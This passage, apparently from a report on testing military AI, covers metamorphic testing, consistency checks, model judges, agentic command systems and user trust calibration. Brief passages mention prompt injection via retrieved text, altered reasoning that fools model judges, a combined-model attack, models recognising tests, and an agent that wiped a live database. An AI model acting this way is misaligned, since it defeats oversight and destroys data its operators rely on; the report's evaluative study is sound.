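Metamorphic testing compares a system's outputs with each other instead of with a correct answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, runs the system again and checks for that effect. The expected connection between the two runs is called a metamorphic relation. If the outputs break it, the system has made a mistake. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) points out that a tester can establish this without knowing the correct output for either input.

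*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives an example from object detection. If someone extends a picture at its edges, the software should still detect everything it detected before. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes several applications to autonomous vehicles, including simulated drones under changes in geometry and environment.

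For a swarm that searches an area, testers could check three relations. Rotating the map by 90 degrees should rotate the plan. Swapping two identical drones should leave the routes unchanged. Adding a drone should not reduce the expected coverage, because the coordinator could leave the extra drone on the ground.

Testers have to rotate everything that affects the search, including the wind and the position of the sun, because otherwise a different plan may be correct. Two different plans may also be equally good, so testers do better to compare coverage than routes. Coverage also varies by chance from one simulated mission to the next. If its standard deviation is five percentage points, and testers average 100 missions before the rotation and 100 after it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.7 points. They might therefore count only differences of more than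 two points as violations.

Invented results for 500 scenarios might look like this:

| Change | What counts as a violation | Violations | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate the map | Coverage changes by more than 2 points | 60 | About 2 |
| Swap two identical drones | Any route changes | 0 | 0 |
| Add a drone | Coverage falls by more than 2 points | 15 | About 1 |

In almost all of the 60 rotation violations, one plan was clearly worse than the other, and the coordinator could have done better by rotating the better plan. So at least about 6% of the 1,000 plans were worse than they needed to be. The true share could be far higher, because two equally bad plans don't violate the relation.

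The pattern of violations can suggest a cause. If most occurred in easterly winds, the training scenarios may have had mostly westerly winds. If 14 of the 15 violations with an extra drone involved more than 24 drones, and the developers never trained with more than 24, the testers have found a limit of the operational design domain.

If 500 swaps produce no violations, the violation rate is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. But some networks ignore the order of the drones by design, so they can't fail this test, and passing it is no evidence of quality. The supplier could similarly have the software plan for all four orientations and choose the plan with the best predicted coverage. That would probably improve the plans, but it would also make the rotation test useless.

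A coordinator that leaves every drone on the ground passes all three tests.

### Mistakes in a chess program that beats everyone

The same idea works on systems that are better than any human judge. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than people. Leela scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Anyone can see who won a game, but even a grandmaster may be unable to tell whether a particular score is correct. The researchers compared Leela's scores for pairs of positions that must have the same value.

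| Pair of positions | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board without pawns, before and after rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

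A difference of 0.5, a quarter of the scale, occurred for about 180 of the rotated or reflected boards. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a blunder, though it estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% before the move and zero after it.

Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of between three and 6.6 but did not eliminate them. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions with the worst inconsistencies to find worse ones. With a stronger setting of Leela, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions the algorithm generated. A low violation rate in random tests therefore provides little assurance if an enemy can search for the exceptions.

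Leela beats every human player despite these mistakes, yet a buyer who rejected any system over a single violation would reject it. How much a violation matters depends on its size and on what happens next, so testers should report both.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on forecasts, where the right answer is unknown until the event. In 10.9% of cases, for instance, GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. GPT-4 is now an old model, but their attempt to fix this fault shows that one kind of inconsistency can become more common as another becomes rarer. When they told the model to consider each question together with its opposite, these violations fell to 2.9%, but large differences between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

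Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They applied ten consistency checks to a range of models and compared the results with the models' accuracy on questions whose answers were by then known. Combined scores correlated with accuracy at up to 0.85 on one set of questions and 0.66 on another. The correlations for individual checks varied widely. One check on conditional probabilities reached 0.92, while the check on opposites gave 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other, where the less consistent models tended to be slightly more accurate. The researchers tested only a few models, and part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

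A forecaster built to adjust its answers so that they agreed became more consistent on the checks it was adjusted for, but it did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. This gives buyers a good reason to keep some relations secret from the supplier, because satisfying a relation is much weaker evidence of a system's quality once developers have trained the system to satisfy it.

Testers can check whether a relation is useful for judging swarm plans, much as Paleka and colleagues did for forecasts. On small cases with exact solutions, they can see whether plans that break the relation have larger optimality gaps than plans that satisfy it. If so, violations are a useful warning in large cases too. If not, the testers need a different relation.

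### Consistent and wrong

Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks. Capable systems can also be consistently wrong, though less obviously. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested two families of leading AI models on financial questions, varying each question in ways that should not affect the answer. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Any method that only looks for disagreement would therefore miss nearly half of the mistakes (0.60 × 0.777 = 47%).

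Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and testers discard every inconsistent output. If mistakes follow the same pattern, this removes 40 of the wrong outputs and leaves 60. In the best case, testers discard no correct outputs, and the error rate falls from 10% to about 6% (60 of 960). That is a useful improvement, but the remaining mistakes look the most trustworthy because they are consistent.

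Using several AI programs as judges has the same difficulty. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) examines what can be learned from judges' disagreements when nobody knows the right answers. If two programs each mark 100 swarm plans as acceptable or unacceptable and disagree on 20, exactly one is wrong each time. Together they have made at least 20 errors, so at least one has an error rate of 10% or more. If they agree on all 100, their answers could all be right or all be wrong.

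Failing a check is stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose a buyer thinks a coordinator is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and a sound one always passes a certain check while a faulty one passes 70% of the time. A coordinator that fails is certainly faulty, but passing raises the probability that it is sound only from 50% to 59%. Passing four such checks would raise it to 81% if a faulty coordinator's results on them were independent, but they rarely are. A coordinator that has never learned to search woodland may pass every one, because it still ignores the woods when the map is turned upside down. Detecting that fault requires a test with a vehicle in the woods.

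## What changes when the system is a language model or a group of agents?

A vehicle detector draws boxes around vehicles and a swarm coordinator allocates drones, so a tester knows what each is for. A large language model takes in text and produces more text, and the same model can summarise patrol reports, draft a supply plan and write software. Its developers trained it first to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of writing and then to follow instructions, not to perform one function that a ministry could test.

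An accuracy figure such as 90% is meaningful only for a named task. A language model that does well in law exams may still drop a digit from a grid reference. The requirement therefore has to describe a use, such as summarising patrol reports, and a test result applies only to that use.

### A requirement for each use

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an evaluation needs to specify, including the task, the system, the inputs, the criteria for a good output and who judges it. The system includes the model's weights, its settings, any tools, the computing allowed for each answer and the prompt, which is the set of instructions added to each request. A supplier who rewrites the prompt after the test has therefore changed the system, just as if they had moved a detector's threshold.

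Suppose an army wants a model to turn ten patrol reports into a one-page summary for a battalion intelligence officer. The scoring guide might look like this:

| Criterion | What graders check | Invented pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Key facts | Facts from an agreed list that appear correctly | 95% of facts |
| Invented facts | Statements that no report supports | None in 98% of summaries |
| Uncertainty | "Possibly two tanks" has not become "two tanks" | 95% of doubtful facts |
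| Usefulness | The officer could brief from it without rereading the reports | 90% of summaries |

In a language model's summary, missing facts correspond to a detector's misses, and invented facts correspond to its false alarms. A very short summary contains few invented facts but leaves a lot out, so the model has to meet the limits on both kinds of error in the same test.

Carro and colleagues distinguish annotators, who label the test data beforehand, from evaluators, who judge the outputs afterwards. Annotators can read the ten reports and list the key facts before the model runs, so most of the grading is checking the summary against that list. An evaluator still has to judge whether the summary is useful. Most of a supply plan also needs an evaluator, because several very different plans may be good. A program can check that each lorry has enough fuel and that each bridge can carry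 the lorries, but an officer has to judge whether the plan serves the commander's purpose. An army that wants the same model for summaries and plans therefore needs a separate requirement, scoring guide and test for each.

Carro and colleagues also warn against confusing a criterion with the metric used to measure it. Some automatic metrics count the words a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. "No tanks north of the river" and "tanks north of the river" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings.

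### When graders disagree

Suppose two intelligence officers grade the same 100 summaries as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 84 and both reject four. Each also rejects six that the other accepts. They agree on 88 summaries, which sounds good. But each officer accepts 90% of the summaries, and two people who accepted 90% at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, shows how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders reached:

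κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Both officers would report that 90% of the summaries are acceptable, but of the 16 summaries that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only four. The matching scores are therefore weak evidence that the model is right 90% of the time.

Officers usually disagree on grades because the grading guide is vague. For example, one officer may reject any summary that leaves out unit names, while the other accepts it. The officers can grade a practice batch, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the guide and grade a fresh batch. The test report should give the kappa for the fresh batch, because agreement on the practice batch partly reflects the discussion. Testers should also hide which outputs a person wrote, and shuffle the outputs because the order in which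 graders see them can bias the scores.

### Models that grade other models

An officer who spends five minutes grading each summary needs about 83 hours to grade 1,000, so evaluators often have a second language model grade them instead, using the scoring guide. Such a judge is cheap and fast, but it also makes errors. Carro and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to favour their own outputs.

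In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026, Ulysse Richard and colleagues review other errors that model judges make. They cite work by Lù and colleagues, who compared model judges with experts and found none that did well on every type of task. Weng and colleagues found that verdicts can change when someone rewords the guide without changing its meaning. Khalifa and colleagues altered a system's written reasoning but not its actions, which raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. An opponent who can influence that reasoning could exploit this. On software tasks, however, Zhuge and colleagues reported that judges able to gather their own evidence were nearly as reliable as humans.

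Even a fairly good model judge distorts the score. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good summaries and 30% of bad ones. If 70% of a model's summaries are good, the judge accepts 75.5% of them (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30). If 95% are good, it accepts about 92%. The score is therefore too high for the weaker model and too low for the stronger one. Testers can correct for this if officers grade a random sample of the same outputs to measure the judge's two error rates, but they have to repeat the check whenever the judge, the guide or the kind of output changes. Richard and colleagues consider model judges better suited to exploration and to sorting outputs for human review than to certification. That seems right for acceptance too, at least until someone has validated the judge on the buyer's own task.

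### Ninety per cent, five times running

A detector normally gives the same answer each time it examines the same image. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it may summarise the same reports well on one run and badly on the next. Richard and colleagues also cite a study by Atil and colleagues, which found that repeated runs can differ substantially even at settings that users expect to remove the randomness.

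Testers therefore need to run each task several times and report both the average success rate and the share of tasks on which the model succeeds every time. If each run succeeds 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To raise that chance to 90%, each run would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

Real runs of the same task are seldom independent, because some tasks are harder than others. These invented models all average 90%:

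| Pattern over 100 tasks | Succeeds in all five runs | Succeeds at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 59% | Nearly 100% |
| 80 tasks always succeed, 20 succeed half the time | 81% | 99% |
| 90 tasks always succeed, 10 never do | 90% | 90% |

An officer who recognises a bad summary from the first model can ask again. Asking again doesn't help with the ten tasks that the third model always fails, so the developers have to find out what those tasks have in common. A supplier could quote the last column as the model's success rate. The requirement should therefore state how many attempts the model gets and who chooses between them.

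For a given number of runs, testers learn more about average success by adding tasks than by repeating the same ones. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, five runs on each of 50 tasks estimate average success about as precisely as single runs on 83 different tasks. Recent models also often identify their situation as a likely test, which makes their behaviour in the field harder to predict.

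### From one answer to a chain of actions

An agent is a model connected to tools, a memory and a program that calls the model repeatedly until the task is finished. It might search a database, read what it finds, decide what to look for next and send a message. In a group of agents, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the work and passes the parts to others, called subagents.

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a programme of this kind. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds, but will not select or strike targets on their own. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding.

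Richard and colleagues start from that promise and ask what such testing could show. They screened 26 official documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each practice, they identified what it assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists. The result is a list of eight assumptions in four groups, and agents weaken all eight.

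| Group | What established tests assume | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents put together new sequences of actions as they work |
| | Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| | The connected tools and platforms stay the same | The system can gain tools and subagents after approval |
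| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early differences spread |
| | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new software version |
| | The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that no engineer specified |
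| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has time to step in | Agents are opaque, change over time and work quickly in large numbers |

In one of the paper's five scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of warships, deciding where the gaps are and which radars, aircraft or sonars to query. Testers who want to know how rough weather affects the picture would usually compare calm days with rough ones. But the agent queries different sensors on rough days, so if the picture gets worse, this comparison can't separate the effect of the weather from the effect of the agent's choices. Text that an agent retrieves may also contain planted instructions, which the model can treat as orders, and checking that a message has the right format won't catch them.

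The agent's memory gives an officer coming on watch an up-to-date picture. But the agent stores its own inferences alongside real observations without marking which is which, so a submarine on the screen could be a fresh sonar contact or a guess from six hours ago. Over weeks, the stored material also changes how the agent behaves. Current practice doesn't trigger a new test, because the software version stays the same. Engineers could freeze the memory to keep the earlier test results valid, but the officer would then lose the up-to-date picture that made the agent useful.

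In another scenario, an orchestrator for campaign planning assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three subagents and combines their work into courses of action. Two headquarters that give it identical information may get different plans. Long chains of steps make the results less reliable. If one error ruins the plan, a 20-step chain succeeds 82% of the time when each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 36% of the time when each step succeeds 95% of the time. These figures assume that the steps are independent, but real agents sometimes notice and repair a mistake and sometimes build on it.

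Each subagent can also do its own job well and still contribute to a bad plan. For example, the supply plan might have fuel arriving on Thursday, while the strike plan schedules the strike for Tuesday. Testing each subagent separately cannot reveal this conflict. Staff officers used to find such problems by talking to one another, but here the orchestrator handles that exchange. Testing the whole group helps only if the effect is large enough to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than that variation.

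### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues find that the public record cannot support the broad claim a ministry would like to make, that an agent system plans safely. The difficulty lies more in the argument that links test results to behaviour in the field, which is one part of an assurance case, than in the results themselves. They propose ten narrower claims and look for methods that could support each.

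| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mission envelope: the agent is dependable in one stated role and context | Scenarios sampled from declared conditions, as for self-driving cars | War is harder to describe in advance than roads |
| Correct path: testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good answer | Step-by-step review of logs; rules on the order of actions | Labelling is slow, and open-ended reasoning has no complete standard |
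| Executable constraints: software checks high-consequence actions first | Rules that block forbidden tool use | Vague goals are hard to turn into rules |
| Discrimination: testers can tell real change from normal variation | Repeated runs from a fixed starting state, then monitoring | Good averages can hide severe local instability |
| Diagnosis: testers can trace a change and judge whether it was warranted | Logs, replays and runs with altered memories | Logs show what was involved, not what caused the change |
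| Correction: a fix reaches everything that relied on the error, in time | Tests that withdraw a fact and trace its effects | Harm can build up before every copy changes |
| Composition: testers can re-establish confidence in the whole group | The same scenarios with different arrangements of agents; attacks on the whole | The practice is immature |
| Interfaces: testers can observe and test messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages; structured handovers | Handover standards are still emerging |
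| Attribution and propagation: testers can trace a failure and its spread | Faults planted at handovers | Checks miss content that is well formed but wrong |
| Emergence: testers can detect new abilities or goals in the group | Monitoring of tool use, coordination and consistency | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

Richard and colleagues judge that the first three claims can be recovered if the methods are mature enough. They judge the same of one part of the fourth, a measured range of variation between runs. Evidence for the other claims comes mostly from early proposals and from research outside military command.

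Executable constraints seem the most useful to a buyer today because they work much like the safety monitor on a drone. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database. A short program between the agent and the database could have blocked any deletion that a person had not approved, and engineers can test such a program with ordinary methods. This approach suits a rule like "Never delete records without approval" but not one like "Stay within the commander's intent", so constraints can prevent particular disasters but do not show that the plans are good.

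The correct-path claim matters because an agent can reach a good answer by a dangerous method. For example, it might produce an accurate summary after opening files that its user had no right to see. A grader who reads only the summary would miss this, but a rule that checks the log for forbidden files would catch it, even if the wording of the summary changed from run to run.

To detect changes in an agent's behaviour during service, engineers can keep a copy of the approved system whose memory stays as it was at approval, and regularly give it a sample of the live inputs. If the outputs of the copy and the system in use come to differ by more than their normal variation, the accumulated memory has probably changed the agent's behaviour. The comparison does not show which of the two is right, since the system in use may have learned something true about the enemy.

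Some experimental evidence suggests that a group of agents needs its own tests. Jones and colleagues, cited by Richard and colleagues, got unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time when they attacked two models separately, but succeeded 43% of the time when they used the two together. Because an attacker chose that combination, the result doesn't give a failure rate for a military system. It does show that a group's safety can't be established by adding up the safety records of its parts.

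The study identifies human supervision as a weakened assumption but does not assess methods for testing it. It sets no pass marks because it leaves the authority that fields the system to decide what is acceptable. Classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Most importantly, Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods and ran no experiments, so the study does not show how often each weakness would cause a failure or which one a ministry should fix first.

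A buyer can also restore some of the assumptions by asking for a less flexible system. The contract could fix the list of tools, clear the memory at the end of each task and require subagents to exchange forms with set fields instead of free text. Established tests would then work better, although the model's randomness would remain. The agent would also be less capable, which may be acceptable for a first purchase but much less so for a ship that needs continuity between watches.

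### Testing Agent Network

Public accounts of Agent Network promise testing but report no results. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer a month before the launch, names Indo-Pacific Command as a co-leader of the project but gives no test figures. The testimony credits Maven and a related data platform with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks, and takes for granted that such tools work. Like the earlier evidence on Maven, these figures measure speed and volume but not accuracy.

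Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, an event organiser's summary from the summer of 2026, describes the testing as still to come. It says two senior officials review the results of each such project every month, but does not explain what they measure. The Pentagon's independent test office might have provided an outside check, but GAO found that after the 2025 cuts its remaining staff had more work than they could handle.

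The number of agents also makes testing difficult. Stanley testified that more than 60,000 had been deployed through the department's general AI platform, which is separate from Agent Network. Suppose testers gave each agent 50 tasks, ran each task five times and spent five minutes grading each output. Grading one agent would take about 21 hours, and grading all 60,000 would take about 600 people a year. An intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Testers will have to sort agents by the harm they could do, using brief checks for an agent that formats leave requests and repeated, independently graded runs for one that presents targets to a commander.

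## When is a user's confidence in the system justified?

A user has calibrated trust in a system when they rely on it where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. An operator who accepts every alert from the vehicle detector has high trust, but not calibrated trust. The operator will usually be right if the detector is good, but the same habit would be dangerous with a poor one. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter definition, in which trust counts as calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that definition, a soldier who trusts a good detector because of the supplier's brochure does not have calibrated trust, even though the detector is trustworthy.

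Researchers call excessive reliance on software automation bias. The opposite error, rejecting software that deserves to be relied on, is algorithm aversion.

### How a careful user can lower the score

Suppose software labels vehicles as friendly or enemy and is right 90% of the time. Its user accepts 95% of the right answers and corrects 40% of the wrong ones:

pair's score = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895

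The user and the software together score 89.5%, slightly less than the software's 90% alone. Per 100 cases, the user corrects four of the software's ten mistakes but also changes 4.5 right answers to wrong ones.

| Change | Pair's score |
|---|---|
| None | 89.5% |
| User accepts every right answer | 94.0% |
| User corrects 60% of wrong answers | 91.5% |
| User corrects every wrong answer | 95.5% |
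| Software is right 95% of the time | 92.3% |

Raising the share of right answers the user accepts by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the score, while raising the share of wrong answers the user corrects by the same amount adds only 0.1. The most effective change is therefore to stop the user from overruling right answers, even though catching every mistake would add slightly more in total. Simply telling users to trust the software more won't achieve this, because a user who accepts everything also accepts the mistakes, and the pair then scores 90%.

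Overruling the software unnecessarily does more damage as the software improves. If the software is right 99% of the time and a user rejects 5% of its right answers, the two together will be right only about 95% of the time, even if the user catches every mistake. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) similarly concludes that calibrating trust helps more where the AI is strong, and recommends raising trust only in those cases. Its estimates come from a crowdsourced setting and may not apply to high-stakes work.

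An army might accept a lower score to catch more of the deadliest mistakes, such as labelling a friendly vehicle as an enemy.

### Behaviour and questionnaires

To measure these rates, testers need cases with known answers. For each case they record the software's answer, the user's answer without help and the user's answer with the software. The test is stronger if they also vary the quality of the software. If soldiers accept as many alerts from a deliberately degraded detector as from a good one, their trust isn't calibrated, however well they score with the good one.

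Questionnaires record how reliable users find a system or how they feel about AI. They are inexpensive and can show why people dislike a tool, but they are poor predictors of what people will do with it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. People with a moderate background may therefore be the most likely to defer to AI. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so the switching rate measures how much people relied on the AI, not whether they were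 wrong to do so.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first survey. On a questionnaire about trust in AI, scored from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59. But when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

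The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI explain the gap, but acknowledge they cannot prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians' score was close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The adjustment should remove some of this effect, but the surveys were also three years apart.

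Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. That figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include trials in which cadets' first answer already agreed with the advice and they had nothing to change. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the number of easier trials in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524).

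Other work has found more under-reliance on AI than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that reached this conclusion across many systems. In the 2026 paper's own question-answering experiment, people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7%.

### Soldiers who distrusted the AI

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an Australian experiment on a task similar to the vehicle detector's. In it, 81 trainee officers watched video clips of a person approaching friendly troops with a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The trainees made the right decision 78% of the time in clear clips and 69% in blurred ones, and the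 labels had no significant effect on accuracy in either type of clip.

Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake. The researchers treat this as a sign that trust is fragile, but the trainees may have been well calibrated. Half the labels were wrong, and in a two-way choice such labels give no information. It would have been more worrying if the trainees had stopped trusting a system that was right 95% of the time. Only 27 of them saw the blurred clips, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. After blurred clips with wrong labels, trainees said in 45% of answers that the labels had harmed their decision, so the questionnaires again didn't match measured behaviour.

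In a larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. The researchers found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

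The study's main measure was willingness to approve a strike, so the published summaries don't show which source deserved more trust. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. People may behave differently in a long campaign, when they are tired and have hundreds of targets to review.

### Patriot in 2003

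Over-reliance has led to deaths in war. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars.

After that, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this precaution failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found the F-18.

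The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but during the campaign Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot also engaged friendly aircraft twice, or about once in every 20,000 sorties. Those two mistakes were among 11 engagements, so nearly one in five decisions to fire was wrong. Operators needed to know the second rate to judge how far to trust an alert. Trust was only one cause of the mistakes, and the board also blamed the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the poor links between air defence systems.

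Rejecting a system's correct output can be even deadlier than trusting a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Confidence scores that match reality

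A user could avoid both errors more easily if the software indicated which of its answers were doubtful. A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 should be real.

To check this, testers take detections with known answers, sort them into bands by score, and compare the average score in each band with the share that were real. These results are invented:

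| Score band | Average score | Detections | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.60 | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.80 | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.95 | 500 | 440 | 88% |

The detector is overconfident in every band. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of detections in each band, is 11 percentage points. Each band needs plenty of detections to measure accuracy precisely. The lowest band has 200, which leaves its share of correct detections uncertain by about seven points either way, and with only 20 the uncertainty would be about 22 points.

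Developers can often correct the scores without retraining the network. A short program can convert a raw score of 0.80 into 0.65 before the operator sees it. The developers should work out the conversion from one set of footage, and the testers should check it on another.

Scores can lose their calibration when conditions change. Suppose that among detections with a score of 0.9, nine are real for every false one. If targets become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, there will be 0.9 real detections for every false one, so only 47% will be real. Testers therefore need to check calibration with a realistic share of targets, and separately for each type of terrain.

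Even well-calibrated scores may not help an operator decide which alerts to check. If 16% of a vehicle detector's alerts are real, it could give every alert a score of 0.16 and be perfectly calibrated, but the operator could not use the scores to tell real alerts from false ones. A missed vehicle gets no score, so operators also need to know the detection rate.

Confidence scores are most useful when they help the user find the software's mistakes. Suppose software that is right in 90 of 100 cases marks 20 as doubtful, and eight of its ten mistakes are among them. If the user accepts the other 80 answers, 78 will be right. The software is right in 12 of the doubtful cases, so the user improves the result only by getting more than 12 of them right. If the user gets 16 right, the user and the software together are right in 94 of the 100 cases.

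A vehicle that is hard for the software to identify is often hard for a person to identify too. This may help to explain a 2020 result by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, cited in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), in which showing users the AI's confidence improved their trust calibration but not their performance. Noti and Chen did improve joint performance in 2023 by choosing when to show people the AI's opinion.

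### Stated limits, training and user trials

Users should know a system's limits before they see its first alert. A statement like "In woodland it misses one vehicle in five, and nobody has tested it in snow" is more useful than an average score. The West Point results suggest that trained users take such information into account. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. However, the description had no connection with the quality of the advice in the experiment, and users who respond to a label like "extensively tested" are well calibrated only if the label is true.

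Training should include the system's mistakes. The Ministry of Defence considers training essential for calibrating users' trust, and wants it to cover edge cases that stress the team of people and AI and force it to fall back on older ways of working. In an exercise with the detector, for example, smoke could disable it halfway through, so that the operators have to search the video themselves. Hawley similarly recommends "tough cases", and reports that Patriot crews before 2003 had mostly practised fixed drills. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that tests still produced similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

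The ministry also requires projects to involve users in development and testing, including after an AI system is retrained. Projects must write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria. One criterion could be that trained operators accept at least 98% of the detector's correct alerts and reject at least 60% of its false ones.

A user trial of this kind needs about 92 wrong answers to measure a 40% correction rate to within ten percentage points. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, that means about 920 cases, and more if each user contributes many of them. Testers could add mistakes to save time, but users who keep seeing mistakes become more alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A trial with too many mistakes would therefore overstate the share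 users will catch in service, though it would still be useful for training.

Users also learn things in trials that they could not learn from a briefing, such as how the detector behaves when the camera shakes. But they may draw the wrong conclusions from a short trial. If the software is right 90% of the time, a user who sees five results has a 59% chance of seeing no mistakes.

### When the user cannot judge the output

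An operator can spot many of the detector's false alarms by looking at the image, but the supervisor of a swarm coordinator usually can't recognise a bad plan. Overruling the coordinator on instinct is therefore likely to lead to worse plans. Suppose 90% of the coordinator's plans are good enough, and dividing the area into fixed strips would be good enough 70% of the time. If the supervisor replaces one in five plans with fixed strips, without being able to tell which plans are bad, the share of plans that are good enough falls from 90% to 86%.

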